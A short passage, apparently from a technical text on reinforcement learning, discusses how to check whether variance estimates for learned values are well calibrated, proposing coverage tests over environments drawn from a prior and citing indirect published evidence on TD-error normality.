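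The scale of the variance does matter for exploration bonuses, risk limits and error bars, and neither fast learning nor high reward is enough to show that it is correct. One could test it directly by drawing many environments from the prior, running the learner in each, solving for the true values and counting how often the intervals contain them. The coverage figures for s and t come from a calculation of this kind for one transition. Published evidence on larger problems is more indirect. The variances in the spring experiment by Arnaoutis and colleagues did not rank the errors correctly, and the normality tests by van der Vaart and colleagues cast doubt on likelihoods that assume normal TD errors.
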